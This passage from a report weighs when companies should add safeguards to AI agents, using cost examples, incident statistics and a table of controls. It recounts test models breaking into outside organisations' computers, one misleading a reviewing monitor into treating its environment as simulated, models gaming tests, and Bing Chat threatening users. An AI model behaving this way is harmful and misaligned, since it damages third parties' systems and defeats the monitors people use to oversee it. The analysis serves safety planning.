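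Neither company has published the total cost, so outsiders cannot calculate a retrofit cost ratio. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Most of that is an ongoing expense that OpenAI would also have had if it had started earlier, so waiting did save it money.

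An example with invented numbers shows how that can affect a company's decision. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year running models in unmonitored tests and training, and monitoring them would add about $20 million a year. If an incident stopped this work for two weeks, about $4 million of it would be delayed. A laboratory that expects one such incident a year would save money by leaving the monitoring off, unless rushed repairs and lost time cost it at least another $16 million.

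That calculation leaves out the organisations whose systems the models broke into. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack on its production servers, and at least two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents didn't know they had anything to repair until Anthropic told them.

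## Which agent safeguards can wait

By June 2026, Anthropic's models had broken into strangers' computers during tests at least twice, in January and in April, but the company knew of no such case. A company deciding whether its own agent needs another safeguard faces the same difficulty, because it has to judge how much weight to give the absence of known incidents. People who work on AI policy disagree sharply about this.

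### The dispute over evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An earlier edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned only that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition adds that a bad measure may be hard to remove, as export-grade encryption was.

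Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. His best evidence is a list of false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's early GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models have since been in use for years, and he says they have had minimal effect on security threats. Others feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example. According to Fortune (2024), Casado admits that investing in technology companies biases him. His firm's later proposals for federal law, described in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, keep the same standard.

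False alarms about a text generator are weak evidence about an agent that can send money. The marginal-risk test also doesn't always favour waiting. A sentence hidden in an invoice can't make an ordinary accounting program pay a stranger, but it may make an agent do so, so part of the added risk is already clear. The bigger problem is that Casado doesn't say what evidence would be enough. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that people who sincerely want evidence-based rules should name the findings that would make them act.

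In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry that demands for more evidence can go on indefinitely. Industries used such demands to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. Companies also control much of the evidence about AI. When Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents may end up in court.

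Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because they supply missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules for AI, including requirements to register advanced models, report incidents, document how to shut a system down and protect whistleblowers.

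Bommasani and colleagues also want policies that produce evidence, such as outside testing and a system for reporting harm. They count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without detonating one. An earlier article with Bommasani as first author called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticise its goals as too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met, and object that it didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. But both groups support requiring companies to reveal more now, so they disagree mainly about bans and limits.

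Process rules have costs. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a few extra models practically negligible, which is probably true for a large developer. Keeping and reading full logs of an agent's work is much more expensive. A demand for evidence can also be justified even when it is self-interested. Railways had an obvious reason to avoid paying for train control, yet the 2004 finding that it would cost more than its safety benefits were worth seems to have been right.

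Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, support rules that produce evidence but oppose most restrictions based on predicted harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it. Early warning systems and incident reports, for example, would be useful however AI develops.

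Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is software security, which they discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers and defenders could both use these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems. In the end, the tools improved security without governments restricting them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the internet's early years were painful, that government action might have reduced the damage, and that the US government has done little to build resilience against AI risks.

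People have to build resilience before the harm occurs, so it isn't a reason to put off every safeguard. For a company, resilience means having logs and reversible payments. Bank customers have already given agents their passwords, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor less convincing when they predict that organisations will give AI important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work.

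### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without an incident. If each task independently has the same chance p of causing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, the highest incident rate consistent with the record at that confidence level.

After 1,000 clean payments, for example, an agent could still be sending three in every thousand to the wrong account. At 2,000 payments a month, that would be 72 wrong payments a year. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine clean flights can't rule out a failure rate of 28%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 33%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

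Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests found six affected runs in 141,006, or about 4.3 in 100,000. At that rate, someone who examined 10,000 runs would have a 65% chance of finding no affected runs. They would need to examine about 70,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

That rate doesn't apply to ordinary agents, because the models had instructions to break into a system and ran without their usual safeguards. An agent that processes invoices would probably attack strangers far less often, but it could have other kinds of problems more often.

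The runs weren't independent either, since four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company. Counting three incidents instead of six runs raises the chance of finding nothing in 10,000 runs to 81%. One partner had built all the affected tests, so even a very large sample of other tests might have shown nothing.

The case that the first search missed brings the total to seven runs. The wider search covered 481 million records, so the rate is about 1.5 per 100 million, almost 3,000 times lower than in the first search. Most of those records had nothing to do with attacking computers, so the lower rate isn't necessarily a better estimate. A company that quotes an incident rate should say which tasks it counted.

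The formula also assumes that someone would notice every incident. If reviewers catch only one in ten, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 30/n. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the records afterward would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the monitor was convinced by the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

A record gathered with one model becomes less useful when that model is replaced. When Anthropic recreated part of that incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. They are safer by this measure, but a company can't assume that every replacement will be.

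Even careful reviewers can give too much weight to weeks without a known incident. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of the model had been involved in the January incident, which nobody had yet discovered. The test ran without the released model's safeguards, so the incident doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it shows that the known record was incomplete.

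### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Some AI systems are much easier to repair than a railway or a car. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard for every user at once, whereas a new safety feature takes decades to reach nearly every car. But a company that uses the model still has to fix its own tools and permissions.

A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and warns that people can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Developers have to do this before training, so those who plan to release the weights can't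 wait for evidence of misuse.

AI is also spreading faster than the personal computer did. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. AI systems can therefore be in wide use before a standards body finishes the first draft of a standard. Wide use may also reveal problems sooner, but only if somebody collects the evidence.

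Testing is less dependable for AI models than for older equipment such as railway couplers, which work the same way during an inspection as in service. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Independent testing would have exposed the faulty fire wraps at nuclear plants, but even an honestly run independent test of a model may produce the wrong result.

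AI can do some of the work of adding safeguards later. Claude checked 9.2 million records for Anthropic, which would have taken one person more than 380 years of full-time work at five minutes per record. But the monitor that Mythos 5 misled was also an AI system, so people still have to check how well such reviews work.

### Sorting the safeguards

Four tests help a company decide which safeguards can wait:

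1. How many parties have to change? A company can put a rule in its own payment system in a day, but it can't make every supplier adopt a new kind of login.
2. Can people undo the harm? If they can, waiting costs less.
3. Would someone see the evidence in time? An accountant may notice a wrong entry within a month, while a stolen document may never come to light.
4. Could the company remove a bad design? If it could, trying the safeguard early is less risky.

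The last test can favour a fairly crude early control. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) describes nineteenth-century rules that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each car. It argues that regulators treated cars like runaway horses and that the flag gave the public a false sense of security. The rule was bad, but nobody had to rebuild a car when it ended. Export-grade encryption, by contrast, stayed in software long after the rule behind it had ended.

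The table applies the tests to the six safeguards introduced at the start, plus approval by a person before the agent acts.

| Safeguard | Who has to change | Can people undo the harm? | Would the need show in time? | Can a bad design go? | When to add it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Mostly the company | Nobody can recreate missing records | No | Easily | Now |
| Stop function | Mostly the company | Depends on the task | Only in an emergency | Easily | Now |
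| Isolation | The company and its partners | Often not, if the agent reaches strangers | Often not | Easily | Now |
| Approval by a person | The company | Depends on the action | Depends on the action | Easily | Now for permanent actions |
| Permissions | The company and toolmakers | Depends on the action | Often, if staff check results | With some rework | Broad limits now, detailed ones later |
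| Monitoring | Mostly the company | Depends on the action | Only with good logs | Easily | Live for serious harm, samples otherwise |
| Identity | Every connected system | Depends on the access | Often not | Slowly | Separate logins now, shared standards later |

Logs are the clearest candidate to come first, because the other decisions depend on them. A company can start by recording the agent's actions, the data it used and who asked for the work, then add detail if investigators need it.

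A stop function is useful only if it exists before the emergency. The affected runs in Anthropic's tests each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would have had time to intervene. The model in the January incident also needed a way to stop, as it broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

An agent's isolation is easier to loosen than to tighten. If the agent starts with no internet access, staff can open one connection when a task needs it. But when an agent starts with full access, other work comes to depend on connections that nobody has listed, and closing them later may break that work.

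A company can give each agent its own login without outside help, and it shouldn't put this off, because without separate logins its logs may not show which agent acted. A standard that lets agents identify themselves to every other company involves many more parties, and a bad shared design can be slow to disappear, as the old registration method in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows. The company can reasonably wait for a better standard if it keeps its agents away from systems that can't tell them apart.

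The Singapore Consensus lists ten principles for managing agents and finds that the methods for applying them vary greatly in maturity. Methods for managing groups of interacting agents are still a subject of research. A company can't yet buy a proven safeguard for such groups, but it can limit how many agents work together and record what they send each other.

### A safeguard that can wait

The numbers in the next two examples are invented. A company's agent reads 2,000 invoices a month and records which department should pay each one. It has its own login and a log, it can change only that field, and it can't send anything outside the company. Accountants check every entry at the end of the month.

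The agent gets 2% of the entries wrong, or 40 a month. Each takes $15 of staff time to correct, so the errors cost $7,200 a year. Detailed permissions would check every entry against the supplier's contract and prevent half the errors, saving $3,600 a year. They would cost $30,000 to build now, so they would take more than eight years to pay for themselves.

There is an even chance that a new tool will cut the price of building the permissions to $10,000 within a year. Even if the company is certain to build them eventually, waiting a year saves an average of $10,000 and costs $3,600 in extra corrections, for an average net saving of $6,400.

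The permissions can wait under all four tests. The company can add them later without anyone else's help, accountants see the mistakes within a month, and staff can correct them. Another reason to wait is that a design written for today's tools might need replacing.

### A safeguard that can't

If the company later lets the same agent pay the invoices, it should revisit the decision. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of a test. He said that each change during a long task should prompt a new assessment of what the model can do and which tools it can use.

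The danger is a fake supplier email that gives a new bank account. The company could require a person to approve any payment to a new or changed account. About 40 of the 2,000 monthly payments would need approval. At ten minutes each and $50 an hour, this would cost $4,000 a year.

Suppose that without the approvals, one payment in 10,000 would go to a fraudster, with an average loss of $20,000. The agent makes 24,000 payments a year, so the company should expect 2.4 frauds a year, costing $48,000. If the approvals stop half of them, they save $24,000, six times their cost.

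The company doesn't know the fraud rate, but approval would still pay for itself with only 0.4 attempts a year, or one in 60,000 payments. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that would take about 180,000 payments without fraud, or seven and a half years. A six-month trial wouldn't be enough, because even if one in 10,000 payments were fraudulent, there would be a 30% chance of finding none.

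The other tests also favour acting now. The real supplier might not complain about a missing payment for a month, and by then the money may be impossible to recover. The company can introduce the approval rule alone and remove it in a minute. The main risk is that approvals take too long. If each one took an hour, the yearly cost would rise to $24,000 and cancel out the expected savings.

### What a defensible delay contains

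The company can reasonably postpone the detailed permissions in the first example, but it should write down what would end the delay. Its policy might look like this:

- **Trigger:** Build the permissions if corrections cost $1,250 in any month, or before the agent gains a new tool.
- **Person responsible:** The accounts manager checks the cost every month and has the authority to suspend the agent.
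- **Retrofit plan:** Engineers have chosen where the permission check will go, and the company has reserved $30,000 and three months of their time.
- **Review date:** In 12 months the company decides again, using the latest price and error rate.

The trigger for adding a postponed safeguard has to leave enough time to build it. If a company spends $2,500 a month correcting errors, permissions that prevented half of them would pay for themselves in two years. But if errors could double during the three months it takes to build the permissions, the company should start when corrections reach $1,250 a month. Governments need more lead time. Transformer warns that a law may come too late if lawmakers wait for a model to cross a danger threshold and then take another 24 months to pass it.

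Somebody also has to watch for the trigger and be able to act on it. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had received a warning, based on earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If one person has this job, a warning is less likely to pass between teams without anyone deciding what to do. That person should report in writing, even though lawyers usually advise against it, and shouldn't lose a bonus if the agent has to be stopped.

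If the company doesn't reserve the money, the retrofit will have to compete with new products for funding just when the agent has become most useful. The company doesn't have to spend the reserve if the trigger never fires. If it won't reserve anything, its decision to wait should account for the chance that it will never build the permissions.

The review date covers problems that the trigger misses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend keeping the option to change what a threshold measures as well as its value, because the original measure may stop tracking the risk. For example, the accounts manager might find that correction costs have fallen because accountants are checking fewer entries. If the company can no longer tell how often the agent is wrong, it should restore the checks or suspend the agent before agreeing to another year's delay.
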